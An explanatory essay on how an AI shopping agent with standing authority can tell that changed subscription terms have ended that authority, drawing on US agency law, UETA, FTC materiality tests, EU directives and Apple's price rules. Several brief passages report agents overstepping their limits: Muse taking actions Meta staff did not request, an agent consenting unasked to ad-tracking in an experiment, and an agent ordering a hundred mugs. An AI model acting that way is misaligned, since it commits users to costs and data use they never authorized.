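# How an AI agent can tell that changed terms have ended its standing authority

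## What it means to give an agent standing authority

Standing authority is permission to repeat an action without asking each time. People have long given it to banks and bookkeepers, and they now give it to AI agents. A user tells an agent to keep a subscription renewed or reorder coffee every month, and then stops thinking about it. The user gives that permission based on certain terms, such as the price, the contract and the seller. If those terms change enough, the next payment may no longer be one the user agreed to. The problem is to determine when that happens and how an agent could notice before paying.

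### Agents, principals and mandates

An AI agent is software that takes a goal, such as buying the cheapest ticket, and carries out the steps itself, including the purchase. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, adds that such software often runs under limits the user sets beforehand, such as a spending cap or a list of approved services, and keeps a log of what it did. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, explains that a chatbot helps to draft an email reply, while an agent can in theory read the incoming message, work out an answer and send it.

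The user is what lawyers call the principal, the person for whom an agent acts. As Rida explains it, European law gives the software no legal personality, so it cannot consent to anything or bear liability. When the agent clicks "I agree", the click generally binds the user only if it falls within a mandate, a recorded authorization that states what the agent may buy or pay and within which limits. The main exception is apparent authority, where the other side had good reason to think the agent had permission. Online contracting rules also require that the buyer had the chance to review and correct the order.

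A mandate can be very short. Rida gives the example "X may purchase up to €100 on behalf of Y", which a European digital identity wallet could carry and a merchant could check online. This mandate specifies an agent, a principal and a spending limit, but not what the agent may buy or on what conditions. Linking a payment mandate to fuller terms is a separate technical problem.

Rida also sorts agents by how much they do alone. The most cautious kind fills a shopping cart and waits for the user's explicit approval. The next kind carries out routine, low-stakes tasks, such as renewing a subscription, within the user's limits. More independent agents book, buy and sometimes sign under an authority that outsiders can verify, or handle a whole chain of tasks from comparing prices to forwarding the invoice. A single $10 monthly renewal is low-stakes, but the same instruction is less clearly so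 after five years, when the renewals total $600 and perhaps nobody has looked at it since the first month.

### A storage plan at $10 a month

Suppose a user reads the sales page of an online storage service. The plan costs $10 a month, shows no ads, and lets the customer cancel any month. The user tells an agent to keep renewing the plan.

The baseline terms are the price and conditions in force at that moment, including those the user didn't mention, such as the amount of storage or the clause on legal disputes. The baseline changes only when the user knowingly gives or confirms authority again. If the price rises from $10 to $12, the baseline stays at $10 until the user learns of the increase and tells the agent to carry on, however many $12 payments have gone through in the meantime.

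With standing authority, the user's decision may come years before the payment. Muse, the consumer agent that Meta launched in September 2026, instead requires a separate approval for each purchase, even if the shopper has already connected the store and saved a payment method, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). One of the payment routes uses a virtual card that works only for the approved purchase. The user sees the terms shortly before paying, so the seller has little time to change them, and the approval ends once the payment clears.

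A general wish is looser than either. "Keep my files backed up" describes an outcome but not the means. A free service or an external drive might do, and the wish doesn't commit the user to paying a particular company $10. The wish also lasts beyond any particular plan. If the storage service raised its price to $40, the user would presumably still want backups, but an agent would be wrong to pay on that ground alone. The wish is a reason to look for another plan or ask the user, and it doesn't settle whether to pay the $40. GeekRadar describes a similar split in Muse, where a standing request to keep looking for a gift can outlast the chat where it began and stay open for days, while the shopper still decides whether to buy.

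### Renewal by silence

Many subscriptions renew without anyone deciding anything. The FTC's *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026), a notice in which the US Federal Trade Commission asks for comments on possible new rules, describes the sales method behind this. A negative option is any sales term that lets the seller read a customer's silence as acceptance of an offer. The Commission counts four main kinds:

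- Automatic renewal, in which a subscription expires and the seller starts and charges for a new one unless the customer cancels. Magazines are the standard case.
- Continuity plans, in which the customer agrees in advance to regular deliveries, of bottled water for example, and keeps getting them until he or she cancels.
- Trial conversions, in which a free or nearly free period turns into a paid one.
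- Prenotification plans, such as product-of-the-month clubs, in which the seller announces each item and then ships and bills it unless the customer declines.

The storage plan renews automatically every month, so the user has given two permissions that are easy to confuse. The first lets the seller charge the user, and the second lets the agent keep the plan going. The FTC notes that US law forbids sellers from putting recurring charges on a debit card or bank account without written authorization.

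If the seller already holds the card number, the agent renews the plan by doing nothing. An agent that checks its authority only before it clicks to buy will never check it here, and the seller will charge the new price anyway. For a plan like this, the agent has to check on a schedule, or whenever it learns of new terms, whether its authority still holds.

### What can change

Price is the obvious thing to watch, and it is only one of nine.

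| What changes | How it might look in the storage plan |
|---|---|
| Price | The seller raises the charge from $10 to $12 a month. |
| Fees | The plan stays at $10, and a $1.50 service fee appears on the bill. |
| Quantity | The same $10 buys half the storage space. |
| Features | Ads appear next to the user's files. |
| Contract length | The monthly plan becomes a twelve-month plan at $10 a month. |
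| Cancellation | The cancel button goes, and the user has to phone. |
| Data use | The seller starts to share billing details with other companies. |
| Dispute terms | New conditions send complaints to private arbitration instead of a court. |
| Seller | Another company buys the service and takes over the billing. |

About half of these have some official standing as terms a customer needs to know. Under the FTC's guidance, a seller who uses a negative option must disclose at least four things: that the offer is a negative option, its total cost, any transfer of billing data to a third party, and how to cancel. The Commission's older rule for prenotification plans adds minimum purchase obligations and whether the charge includes postage and handling. Together, the lists cover price, fees, commitment, cancellation and one kind of data use, but not ads, storage space, arbitration or a change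 of owner. They set out only what a seller must disclose before a sale, and users rely on more than that. A user who asked for an ad-free plan, for example, was plainly relying on the absence of ads.

Several of the changes in the table leave the monthly charge the same. Halving the storage for $10 doubles the price per gigabyte. A twelve-month contract at $10 a month commits the user to $120, rather than the old plan's $10. GeekRadar makes the same point about one-off shopping, where an order for the wrong shoe size at the right price has a plausible total. A spending cap of $10, the kind Rida has in mind for routine renewals, would stop the $12 charge, and would also stop the service fee if the cap applied to the whole bill. A list of approved services might stop payments to a new owner, but neither limit would address the ads.

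### Did it change, does it matter, is it still covered?

It helps to keep three questions apart, because they call for different evidence.

To tell whether the terms have changed, the agent needs a copy of the baseline terms to compare with what the seller offers today. Bills are a poor substitute. When a free trial becomes a paid subscription, the charge rises from nothing to $10, but the terms stay the same because the increase was in the contract from the start. Bills also miss changes such as the new ads, which alter the terms without affecting the charge.

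*Does the change matter?* Some changes don't matter, such as a new name for the plan or a billing date that moves by a day. Few users would want a message about a price cut to $9, either. Law has tests of importance, which it calls materiality, but importance also varies between users. New data-sharing terms could be intolerable to a solicitor who stores client files with the seller and of no interest to someone who stores ten years of holiday photographs.

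Whether the authority still covers the payment depends on what the user said and what the user can reasonably have meant. Often, only important changes end the authority, but this rule fails when the user has been specific. If the user had said "keep it renewed, up to $15", the authority would cover a rise from $10 to $14, even though most people would call a 40% increase important. A rise to $10.50 would be trivial, but the authority would not cover it if the user had said "never pay more than $10 for this". Authority can also end even if the terms don't change. A student who says "keep it until I hand in my thesis" has not authorized the payment after that, even at the same $10.

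The instruction in the example has no price ceiling or end date, and its wording alone doesn't settle whether it covers $12, or $10 with ads. Such gaps are normal, because few people write out detailed terms when they ask a program to keep their storage going. An agent that stops at every difference will often ask the user to approve things the instructions already settle, but one that pays whenever the difference seems small to it is replacing the user's limits with its own judgment of what matters.

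### What consumer agents could do by late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, many people had an agent that could in principle take an instruction like this one. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), its launch page of September 8, presents Muse as a personal agent that helps people "proactively". By Meta's account in Ortutay's report, it can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate. Six weeks later, Mark Zuckerberg told financial analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set Muse up and that a quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*. These are Meta's own figures from an earnings call, and setting up an agent doesn't show that someone trusts it with a recurring bill.

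The payment side also grew quickly. Konrad (2026) reported in *Data* that Muse pays through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe, and that Link served about 200 agents by mid-October. OpenAI and Anthropic also used Link, though not yet for purchases by agents. Muse can check out at Shopify stores, but Amazon blocks Muse from its retail site, according to Albu (2026) in *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI*.

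*Alexa can now manage your Amazon billing complaints, subscription changes, and more* (Sood, 2026) describes an October update to Amazon's assistant. The update lets any US customer ask Alexa to skip or pause a delivery from Subscribe & Save, Amazon's repeat-order service, or to change how often deliveries arrive. Customers can also ask about a charge they don't recognize.

Most of the work on subscriptions went into finding and ending them. With access to a user's bank and card data, Muse can go through recurring payments, pick out unused services and help cancel them, according to 정 (2026), *"구독 끊고 예금도 옮긴다"⋯AI가 바꾸는 '돈 관리'*, a Korean article relaying a CNBC report. The article also cites ScribeUp, a subscription-management service that uses AI, which found that cancellation requests rose about 80% in a year and that the average cancelled service cost $17.39 a month. These figures come from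 one firm's customers, so they are weak evidence about everyone else. PYMNTS's *This AI Agent Ends Subscriptions Without a Phone Call* (2026) reported in August that Rowan, an agent from the budgeting company Rocket Money, texts customers when it spots a possible saving and then acts on it.

Continuing a subscription has received less attention than cancelling one. According to GeekRadar, Muse's approval rule takes effect at checkout, so it does not cover a storage plan that the seller bills directly, which never goes through a checkout. The agent also does not always stay within its instructions. In November, PYMNTS's *Meta Staffers Say Muse AI Agent Made Unauthorized Booking* (2026) reported that Meta employees had complained that Muse took actions they did not request.

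Still, an agent can already get much of the information it would need to notice changed terms. PYMNTS's *Consumer AI Agents Put the Subscription Economy on Notice* (2026) describes agents that can read the inbox, the card statement and every renewal. A card statement would show the rise to $12 but not the ads or the arbitration clause. To find those, the agent would have to open the seller's email and compare it with what the user first agreed to.

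## When changed circumstances end an agent's authority

An agent that finds new terms in a seller's email still has to work out whether the old instruction covers them. Human agents have long had the same problem. Under American law, an instruction can lapse without anyone withdrawing it, once the agent should realize from events that the principal would no longer agree. Courts developed this rule for people, so it applies to an AI agent only by analogy, and the analogy fails in some ways that affect the user's finances.

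### The rule for human agents

The usual starting point is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of judge-made law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors. Restatements are not statutes, but courts often follow them. Under § 2.01, in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority if the agent reasonably believes, when acting, that the principal wishes the act. That belief must rest on the principal's "manifestations", meaning what the principal has said or done.

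Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's free law-school text *Agency* (2025) reproduces with examples, sets how far an agent's authority extends. Authority covers what the principal's words designate or imply, plus whatever is "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. A driver told to take a package across the country may therefore buy gasoline on the principal's account. If the agent knows what the principal meant by an instruction, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the test is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would read the words in context. That context includes circumstances the agent has notice of and the agent's duty of loyalty.

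The test applies to the agent's understanding "when the agent determines how to act", which may be years after the principal gave the instruction. An agent that makes a monthly renewal therefore has to meet the test every month.

Section 3.06 lists the ways in which authority ends, such as death, loss of capacity and revocation. Under the fourth item, which § 3.09 repeats, authority ends when changed circumstances mean that the agent "should reasonably conclude that the principal no longer would assent". The principal doesn't have to revoke anything, or even know what has happened. Authority ends even if the agent fails to draw that conclusion, because the test is what the agent should conclude.

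### An order to buy silver

The rule already appeared in the current Restatement's predecessor, the Restatement (Second) of 1958, which covered unspecified events in § 108 and changes in value or business conditions in § 109. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Implied Termination* (2016) gives the standard example, in which a principal wants an agent to buy silver and the price doubles overnight. According to the textbook, such a change might lead to a reasonable inference that the agency should end or pause.

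If the order is for 1,000 ounces and the price goes from $30 to $60 an ounce, an agent who buys in the morning spends $60,000 of the principal's money when the principal expected to spend $30,000. The purchase still fits the words "buy silver", but the agent has lost a good reason to think that the principal wants it.

The textbook says "might" because a rise in the price of silver doesn't always end the agent's authority. A jeweler who must deliver silver cutlery by Friday may have to buy at almost any price, and would be furious with an agent who waited. An investor who ordered silver because it looked cheap would probably want the agent to stop. A principal who said "get it today, whatever it costs" has already answered the question. The price rise is the same in each case, so the agent has to know why the principal wanted the silver to tell them apart.

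The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly about the Civil War in *Williams v. Paine*, which Chest of Books' *Agency Interests Of State As Affecting Continuance* quotes. An army lieutenant and his wife had signed a power of attorney over vacant land in Washington in 1859, but the land did not sell until late 1864 or early 1865, after the war had begun. The Court held that the outbreak of war does not automatically revoke every agency, because the result depends on the circumstances and the kind of agency. It pointed out that the couple had wanted the money and that the taxes on the land were a burden. The war gave them no obvious reason to change their minds about selling.

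So the silver example doesn't give a percentage an agent could apply elsewhere. A storage plan that goes from $10 to $40 a month has risen by a larger percentage than the silver did, yet the extra $30 is trivial to some users and a serious expense to others.

### The argument, step by step

Applied to a recurring payment, the reasoning goes like this:

1. An agent has actual authority for a payment only if, when making it, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wishes it.
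2. That belief must rest on the principal's words and conduct, read in the light of what the agent knows by then.
3. The user gave the instruction with certain terms in view, so the words are evidence of a wish to buy on those terms or on terms reasonably close to them.
4. The terms have changed, and the agent has notice of the change.
5. A reasonable person in the agent's position would conclude that this user would not agree to the new terms.
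6. The agent therefore has no actual authority for the next payment, although the user has revoked nothing.

The first two steps come from the Restatement. The claim about terms in view needs more defense, because "keep it renewed" contains no price. Deborah DeMott, a Duke University law professor, was the reporter (in effect, chief drafter) for the Restatement (Third). In *The Fiduciary Character of Agency and the Interpretation of Instructions* (2014), DeMott argues that an agent's duty of loyalty affects how the agent should read an instruction, as well as how the agent should carry it out. An agent who knows that the principal would not want a purchase can't justify the purchase by a literal reading that permits it. On this view, the agent should fill in the missing price ceiling on the user's behalf, and it would be disloyal to treat its absence as permission to pay any amount.

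That seems right for a jump to $40. It is less decisive for a rise to $12, since a loyal agent could sensibly think that the user cares about having the storage and wouldn't mind paying two dollars more. Most real disputes will be about whether a reasonable person would conclude that the user has stopped agreeing. To judge that, the agent needs facts about the user as well as loyalty.

It can also be unclear whether an agent has notice of a change. A human bookkeeper who opens the seller's letter plainly has notice of the new price. The case is harder if the letter sits unread in an inbox the bookkeeper has permission to search, and an AI agent with access to ten years of email will often be in that position.

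### Objections

Sellers can object that they can't safely take an agent's order if its authority can end because of an inference they can't see. A storage company with a million customers can't find out what each of them told an agent, or whether the agent should have had doubts. Some legislation gives sellers more protection. The Montana Legislature's *Circumstances that terminate agency* lists five events that end an agency, such as the end of its term or the agent's death, and each ends it only "as to every person having notice". The list does not include a change of circumstances.

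The Restatement answers the complaint by separating the principal's relationship with the agent from the principal's relationship with the seller. The changed-circumstances rule determines what the agent may do as between agent and principal. Whether the seller can hold the principal to the deal depends partly on what the seller reasonably believed. The complaint therefore supports protecting sellers, but it gives little reason to let agents keep paying. It is also weaker for a seller who changed the terms than for one who merely filled an order, because a seller who changed the terms knows that customers signed up at the old price.

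Another objection is that some users want a tool that does what they said. Literal obedience is predictable, and users who asked for renewal may be angry if the agent lets the plan lapse based on a guess about their preferences. The Restatement gives this objection some weight. Under § 8.09, an agent must comply with the principal's lawful instructions, and under § 2.02, a meaning that the agent knows the principal intended takes priority over a reasonable person's reading. If a user says "renew it at any price," the agent has nothing to infer about price. The changed-circumstances rule works as a default for users who didn't say what to do if the terms changed, and it would be odd to assume that they all wanted the most literal reading.

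The most troubling objection, at least for software, is that the agent may guess wrongly. If it reasonably but mistakenly believes that the user is content with $12, it still has authority, because authority under § 2.01 depends on the agent's reasonable belief and not on the user's actual state of mind. But that rule provides no remedy when an agent wrongly concludes that its authority has ended. The agent may then let the plan lapse, and the user may lose files.

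Sometimes the agent can't tell whether the user would still want the payment. Section 3.09 doesn't clearly end its authority then, since nothing shows that the user would refuse. But § 2.01 requires a reasonable belief that the user wishes the payment, and an agent that can't tell doesn't have one. Read together, the two sections favor treating real doubt as a lack of authority, though a court might instead let the original instruction stand until something overrode it. Human agents seldom need a ruling on this because they can call the principal and ask.

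### Never covered, suspended, narrowed or ended

When people say that an agent's authority "no longer applies," they could mean several things, and what the agent may do next depends on which one is true.

| State of the authority | What it means | An example from the storage plan |
|---|---|---|
| It never covered the act | The act fell outside the instruction from the start. | At renewal, the agent adds an antivirus package for $30. |
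| Suspended | The agent must hold off for now, but the authority may come back. | The renewal page shows $400, apparently a typing error that the seller will correct. |
| Narrowed | The agent may still do some of what it could do before. | The price of extra storage triples, while the basic plan stays at $10. |
| Ended | The agent needs a fresh decision from the user. | The seller closes the plan and offers a business plan at $40. |

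Open Casebook gives an example of an act that the agent's authority never covered. Paul hires Adam to sign contracts to buy first-edition gaming books. The seller, Paul's nemesis from junior high, slips in a clause requiring arbitration of Paul's old bullying claims. Adam's authority to buy books didn't let him sign away Paul's right to a trial over something unrelated. Open Casebook compares this to *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina*, in which a tax and estate-planning attorney signed an arbitration agreement that came with a hospital admission form. The court held that the attorney lacked authority.

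An agent can exceed its authority even when no price or policy has changed, so an agent that only compares today's terms with the baseline terms could miss the problem. TinyFish's *The Load-Bearing Word*, a software vendor's newsletter, describes an experiment in which researchers asked an AI agent to subscribe to a creator on a mock website. The user had authorized only the subscription, but the agent also consented, without asking, to the use of the user's data for personalized advertising because it had concluded that the step was compulsory.

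The table makes the line between suspended and ended authority look more settled than it is. The textbook account of the silver order allows for either, whereas § 3.09 refers only to authority that "terminates". Suppose silver falls back to $30 the next afternoon. The agent can now buy if the overnight rise only suspended its authority, but it arguably needs a new instruction if the rise ended that authority, even though the principal would probably be happy with the purchase. The time-of-action test in § 2.01 favors the more practical answer, that the agent can buy, because the agent again has good reason to believe that the principal wants silver at $30. But that is an inference from the text, and a price that doubles and halves within two days gives the agent a decent reason to check anyway.

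Narrowing of authority has no section of its own either. It follows from judging authority one act at a time, since a change may remove the agent's reason to believe it is authorized to make one purchase without affecting its reason to believe it can make another.

### Why "void" is the wrong word

When a price rise ends an agent's authority, it is accurate to say that "the authority has ended" and that a payment made afterward "was unauthorized". Calling the authorization "void" is inaccurate, because in legal usage something void has no legal effect and usually never had any, whereas this instruction properly covered fourteen payments before the terms changed. A *voidable* contract, by contrast, binds until the person with the right to cancel it does so. Neither term describes an act beyond an agent's authority, which doesn't bind the principal merely because the agent did it, though the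 principal may be bound for some other reason.

A user can still be bound through apparent authority, which depends on what an outsider could reasonably infer from the principal's conduct (Rasmusen 2004). If the user connects an agent to the storage account and lets it handle every renewal for two years, the seller may reasonably assume that the next renewal is authorized too, whatever limit the user privately had in mind. Under § 3.11, the end of actual authority does not by itself end apparent authority, which lasts as long as the seller can reasonably believe that the agent still has actual authority.

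Many consumer agents work through the user's own login, so the seller may not realize an agent is involved. In agency law this makes the user an *undisclosed principal*. Under § 2.06, such a principal can't rely on private instructions that cut the agent's authority below what an outsider who knew about the principal would reasonably have expected. A secret $10 ceiling may therefore not protect the user against a seller who saw only a normal checkout.

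The user can also become bound by ratifying an unauthorized act, which means approving it afterwards. The user can approve through conduct, but approval generally counts only if the user knew the material facts. A user who sees the $12 charge, understands what it is and tells the agent "that's fine" has ratified it. If the user never looked at the statement, they have a much stronger argument that they didn't ratify the charge, though the law can sometimes treat notice to an agent as notice to the principal.

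Neither doctrine excuses the agent, because § 8.09 gives an agent a duty to act only within its actual authority. A principal who has to pay the seller because of apparent authority may therefore still have a claim against the agent. If the storage company charges the card directly, the agent may not have made the payment. In that case, whether the agent's authority had ended affects what it should have told the user, while the seller's right to the money depends on the seller's contract with the user.

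### Software is not a legal agent

None of this applies directly to an AI agent, because the Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons, in which the agent consents to act for the principal. Kleinberger (2011) writes in a textbook on agency law that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as a go-between. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) nonetheless finds agency law a useful guide to liability when an AI agent exceeds its authority, as long as nobody takes the comparison to mean that software is like a person.

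The law that does apply to software was written for simpler machines. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, is a model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. UETA uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. According to the official comments, such a program is a tool, and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results.

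Minnesota's version of Section 14, set out in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Automated Transactions*, lets two electronic agents form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or the resulting terms. It also lets an electronic agent form a contract with a person. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* infers that today's shopping agents can probably commit their users to purchases without human review.

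Section 14, however, rules out only the argument that no contract exists because no human reviewed the transaction. It leaves the contract's terms to other law. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) describes an agent that fills a gap in its instructions and leaves the user paying for a hundred self-heating mugs of matcha. Section 14 does not address an agent that has gone beyond its instructions.

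UETA's other sections are not much help to the user with the mugs. Under § 9, an order from a person's computer counts as that person's act, and the comments' example is a machine "programmed to order goods" when inventory data falls within set parameters. The order's effect still depends on context and surrounding circumstances, so a user could argue that a purchase far outside the parameters should be treated differently. Section 10 lets an individual avoid the effect of some mistakes, but only mistakes the individual made while dealing with somebody else's machine. If the user's machine makes the error, the dispute is governed, according to the comments, by any agreed security procedure or, failing that, by the general law of mistake.

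The tool theory can therefore leave a user worse off than agency law would. If a human agent buys silver at the doubled price without authority, the principal may be free to refuse the deal, unless apparent authority or ratification applies. The tool theory treats the same purchase by a program as the user's own.

As TinyFish recounts it, Singapore's Court of Appeal in 2020 held trading firms to cryptocurrency trades that their programs had made at roughly 250 times the market rate. The legal issue was mistake rather than authority, and the court looked at what the programmer knew, because a deterministic program does only what it was programmed to do. The court limited this reasoning to deterministic programs, so an AI agent that interprets an instruction for itself could be treated differently. The drafters' comments to UETA mention programs that might one day act "autonomously, and not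 just automatically", and leave it to courts to take account of them.

Commentary from 2026 has begun to address this gap, but there is no agreement yet on who should bear the loss. The law firm FBT Gibbons distinguishes permission in a system's settings from legal authority. In its example, a user tells an agent to reorder "the usual" printer toner, which is out of stock. The agent picks a substitute from an unfamiliar merchant and pays extra for overnight delivery. The purchase is below the spending limit and follows the configured substitution rule, but it is unclear whether the user authorized it. The merchant has a valid login, a confirmed payment and a delivered product. FBT Gibbons expects many of these disputes to arrive as chargebacks, in systems that companies built to catch stolen cards.

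In *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (2026), Wu reasons that if software is only an instrument, then the company that provides it is what can hold authority and exceed it. The commentary concerns a computer-access dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, whose assistant shops on Amazon for its users. In August 2026 a federal appeals court lifted an order against Perplexity on the ground that it is the user who accesses Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. Wu proposes that providers should be presumed to share the user's right of access unless they use the session for their own purposes.

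That test would catch a provider that exploits a user's account. It would probably not catch an agent that renews a $10 plan after the price has risen to $40, since the agent is still doing what the user asked and its provider gains nothing. Yet a human agent could well have lost authority by then. Wu was writing about hacking law and did not need to address outdated instructions, but the example shows that loyalty to the user and attention to changed terms are separate requirements.

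The user's weak position against the seller is a reason to design agents that follow the human rule. If a court would probably hold the user to the $40 renewal, the user's best protection is an agent that stops before paying when a reasonable person with the same information would see that the user no longer agrees.

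## What makes a change in terms material

An agent that should stop when its user would no longer agree to the terms needs a way to tell which changes matter. Regulators and one large company wrote the existing tests for related problems rather than for AI agents. These problems include misleading advertisements, redesigned digital services, unexpected card charges and app subscription price increases. The four kinds of test depend on how important a change is to a reasonable consumer, how much it harms the use of the product, how far a charge departs from what the payer expected, or whether an increase exceeds a set threshold.

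Three possible changes to the storage plan illustrate the differences. The price could rise from $10 to $11 a month, rise to $16, or stay at $10 while ads appear next to the user's files. To apply the European rules, this section assumes that the seller offers the plan in Europe at the same figures.

### Importance to a reasonable consumer

In a letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) set out how it decides whether a seller has deceived people. The deception has to be material, which means "likely to affect a consumer's choice of or conduct regarding a product". That conduct can come after the purchase, as in the FTC's complaint against Volkswagen, mentioned in a footnote, over inaccurate instructions for fitting an oil filter. By the same reasoning, a change to the storage plan would be material if it led customers to move to a smaller plan or copy their files elsewhere, even if they never cancelled.

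The Commission presumes that a seller's express claims are material, because a business is unlikely to advertise something it thinks customers don't care about. Depending on the facts, it also presumes that information about a product's central characteristics is material, and in past cases it has found information about purpose, safety, effectiveness and cost to be material. A seller can offer evidence against the presumption. Where no presumption applies, the Commission may consider a consumer survey, credible testimony, or the fact that a product with the feature costs more than a comparable one without it.

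The letter is a policy statement, not a statute, and two commissioners dissented from it, but it has lasted. The FTC attached it to its decision in *Cliffdale Associates*, and BBB National Programs' *Politics Aside, Advertising Gains Guidance on Deception and Substantiation in the 1980s* describes it as the basis of all the agency's deceptive-advertising cases for nearly four decades. The FTC (2016) repeated the same definition in a later policy statement.

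The test concerns what a seller said or left out before a sale, so applying it to a later change means imagining that the seller knew about the change at sign-up and kept quiet. If customers had known the plan would cost $16 within a year, some would surely have chosen differently, so that rise is material. The rise to $11 is less clear. It concerns cost, which points toward materiality, but the seller could reply that hardly anyone picks a storage service because of a one-dollar difference. The FTC accepts this kind of argument, since it treats even a real difference between products as immaterial if it is unlikely to affect choices.

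The ads may be the easiest of the three to decide. The seller made an express claim on its sales page that the plan had no ads, then stopped honoring it. An agent could also check prices. If ad-free storage generally costs more than the same storage with ads, some customers are paying to avoid ads.

The Commission is more cautious about acting against sellers of products that are cheap, easy to judge and frequently bought. A seller who misleads those customers tends to lose the next sale, which discourages deception even without the regulator. This reasoning may apply less to a $10 monthly storage plan that renews automatically, because the customer may not be judging the plan at each renewal and the seller has less reason to worry about losing the next sale.

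### Harm to the use of the product

European law has a test for changes to the product itself. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), usually called the Digital Content Directive, covers digital products that a customer receives over a period of time. Its digital services include cloud computing, according to legalblog.ie's *Digital Content [EU]*, so it should cover the storage plan. Member states have had to apply it since January 1, 2022. The European Union meant to fully harmonize the rules on modification, so the test shouldn't vary from country to country.

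Article 19 first limits which changes a seller may make. A seller can always do what is necessary to keep the service in line with the contract. For any other change, the contract must allow it and give a valid reason for it, the customer must not pay extra, and the seller must explain the change clearly.

Even if a change meets those conditions, the customer may end the contract free of charge if the change "negatively impacts the consumer's access to or use of" the service, "unless such negative impact is only minor". The customer has 30 days to do so from the notice or the change, whichever comes later.

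Whether the ads are a material change depends on how intrusive they are. A small banner beside a list of files probably has only a minor effect on storing and fetching them, while a thirty-second video before every download clearly has more than a minor effect. Article 19 contains no figure for "minor", and many real cases would fall between these two.

The customer loses this right to leave if the seller lets them keep the old version at no extra cost. Offering the plan with ads at $10 or without ads at $13 doesn't meet that condition, because the customer would have to pay $3 a month more to keep what they already had.

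Article 19 is little help with a plain price rise. Raising the price from $10 to $11, or to $16, doesn't alter the service, so other contract law has to deal with it. But if the seller adds a photo editor the customer didn't ask for and raises the price to $16 to pay for it, that is a modification at additional cost. Article 19 on its face doesn't allow this, even though the customer pays the same extra $6 as in a plain rise to $16.

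### Departure from what the payer expected

A third kind of test comes from payments law, and it is the closest of the four to the problem of standing authority. Article 76 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015), known as PSD2, gives people a refund from their bank for some payments that they did authorize. It covers payments initiated by or through the payee, such as a seller's monthly charge to a stored card. The payer has to meet two conditions:

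- The authorization did not specify the exact amount.
- The charge "exceeded the amount the payer could reasonably have expected", given the payer's previous spending pattern, the contract with the bank and the relevant circumstances.

If the bank asks, the payer has to prove both. A payer who succeeds gets the full charge back, so the refund in the storage example would be $16, not just the extra $6.

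In effect, the law treats an open-ended authorization as having an unwritten ceiling, based on what this payer has been paying. After fourteen charges of $10, a charge of $11 is probably below the ceiling, since people know that subscription prices creep up, but a charge of $16 probably isn't. The answer could change if the seller wrote a month beforehand to announce the new price, because the bank could then argue that the customer should have expected $16. The ads make no difference under this test, since the charge is what the payer expected.

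If the user authorized "$10 a month", Article 76 doesn't apply, because the authorization specified the exact amount. But the user may then have a better argument, that nobody authorized a $16 charge. Under the current rules, a bank must refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day unless it suspects the customer of fraud, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). If the user instead agreed to pay "the current price", the expectation test applies.

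A change in the exchange rate doesn't count as a surprise if the bank used the reference rate it had agreed with the customer, so a European whose plan is priced in dollars can't then use a stronger dollar as grounds for a refund. For euro direct debits, it doesn't matter whether the payer expected the amount, because they can get the money back without giving a reason.

PSD2 still applies, but the EU is close to replacing it. In the text of the new Payment Services Regulation that the Council of the EU circulated in April 2026, Article 62 keeps both conditions in almost the same words. Article 63 gives the payer eight weeks to ask for a refund and the bank 15 business days to answer.

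The negotiators had considered an earlier proposal to extend the no-reasons refund to merchant-initiated transactions, which include a typical subscription charged to a stored card. This would have let a European user reclaim even the $11 charge without explaining why it mattered. In a joint statement with other trade groups, EuroCommerce (2025) objected that the extension would undermine legal certainty and sustainable business models, and noted that Parliament's version excluded such payments. The April text also excludes them.

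Berryman (2026) reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the Council adopted its position on October 29 by 27 votes to none. A European Parliament committee approved the regulation on December 1, and The Portugal Brief gives December 14 as the date of the final vote. According to Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, the regulation would enter into force on the twentieth day after publication, and most of it would apply 21 months later. Banks would therefore work under PSD2's version of the expectation test until at least autumn 2028.

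### Set numbers

Apple's rule for price increases on subscriptions billed through its App Store takes almost no judgment to apply. According to Apple's *Handling subscription price changes*, a seller needs the subscriber's explicit consent if the increase is more than 50% of the current price and more than $5 per billing period (or $50 a year for annual plans). The seller also needs consent where local law requires it and for any second increase within twelve months. If the subscriber never agrees to such an increase, the subscription expires at the end of the billing cycle. For other increases, Apple only notifies the subscriber, and the new price takes effect unless the subscriber cancels.

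Until May 2022, Apple required subscribers to agree to every price increase and cancelled the subscriptions of those who didn't, according to MacRumors' *Apple Now Letting Developers Automatically Charge for Some Subscription Price Increases*. Several of the site's readers were unhappy that Apple had relaxed the rule, and the most popular comment was that price increases should require new agreements.

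Raising the price from $10 to $11 is an increase of 10% and $1, so the subscriber just gets a notice. Raising it to $16 is an increase of 60% and $6, which is over both limits. A rise to exactly $15 is over neither, so the seller could charge an extra $60 a year without consent. Because the rule requires consent only when an increase is over both limits, it can also give strange results at other prices. With only a notice, a $2 plan could triple to $6, and a $100 plan could go up to $145.

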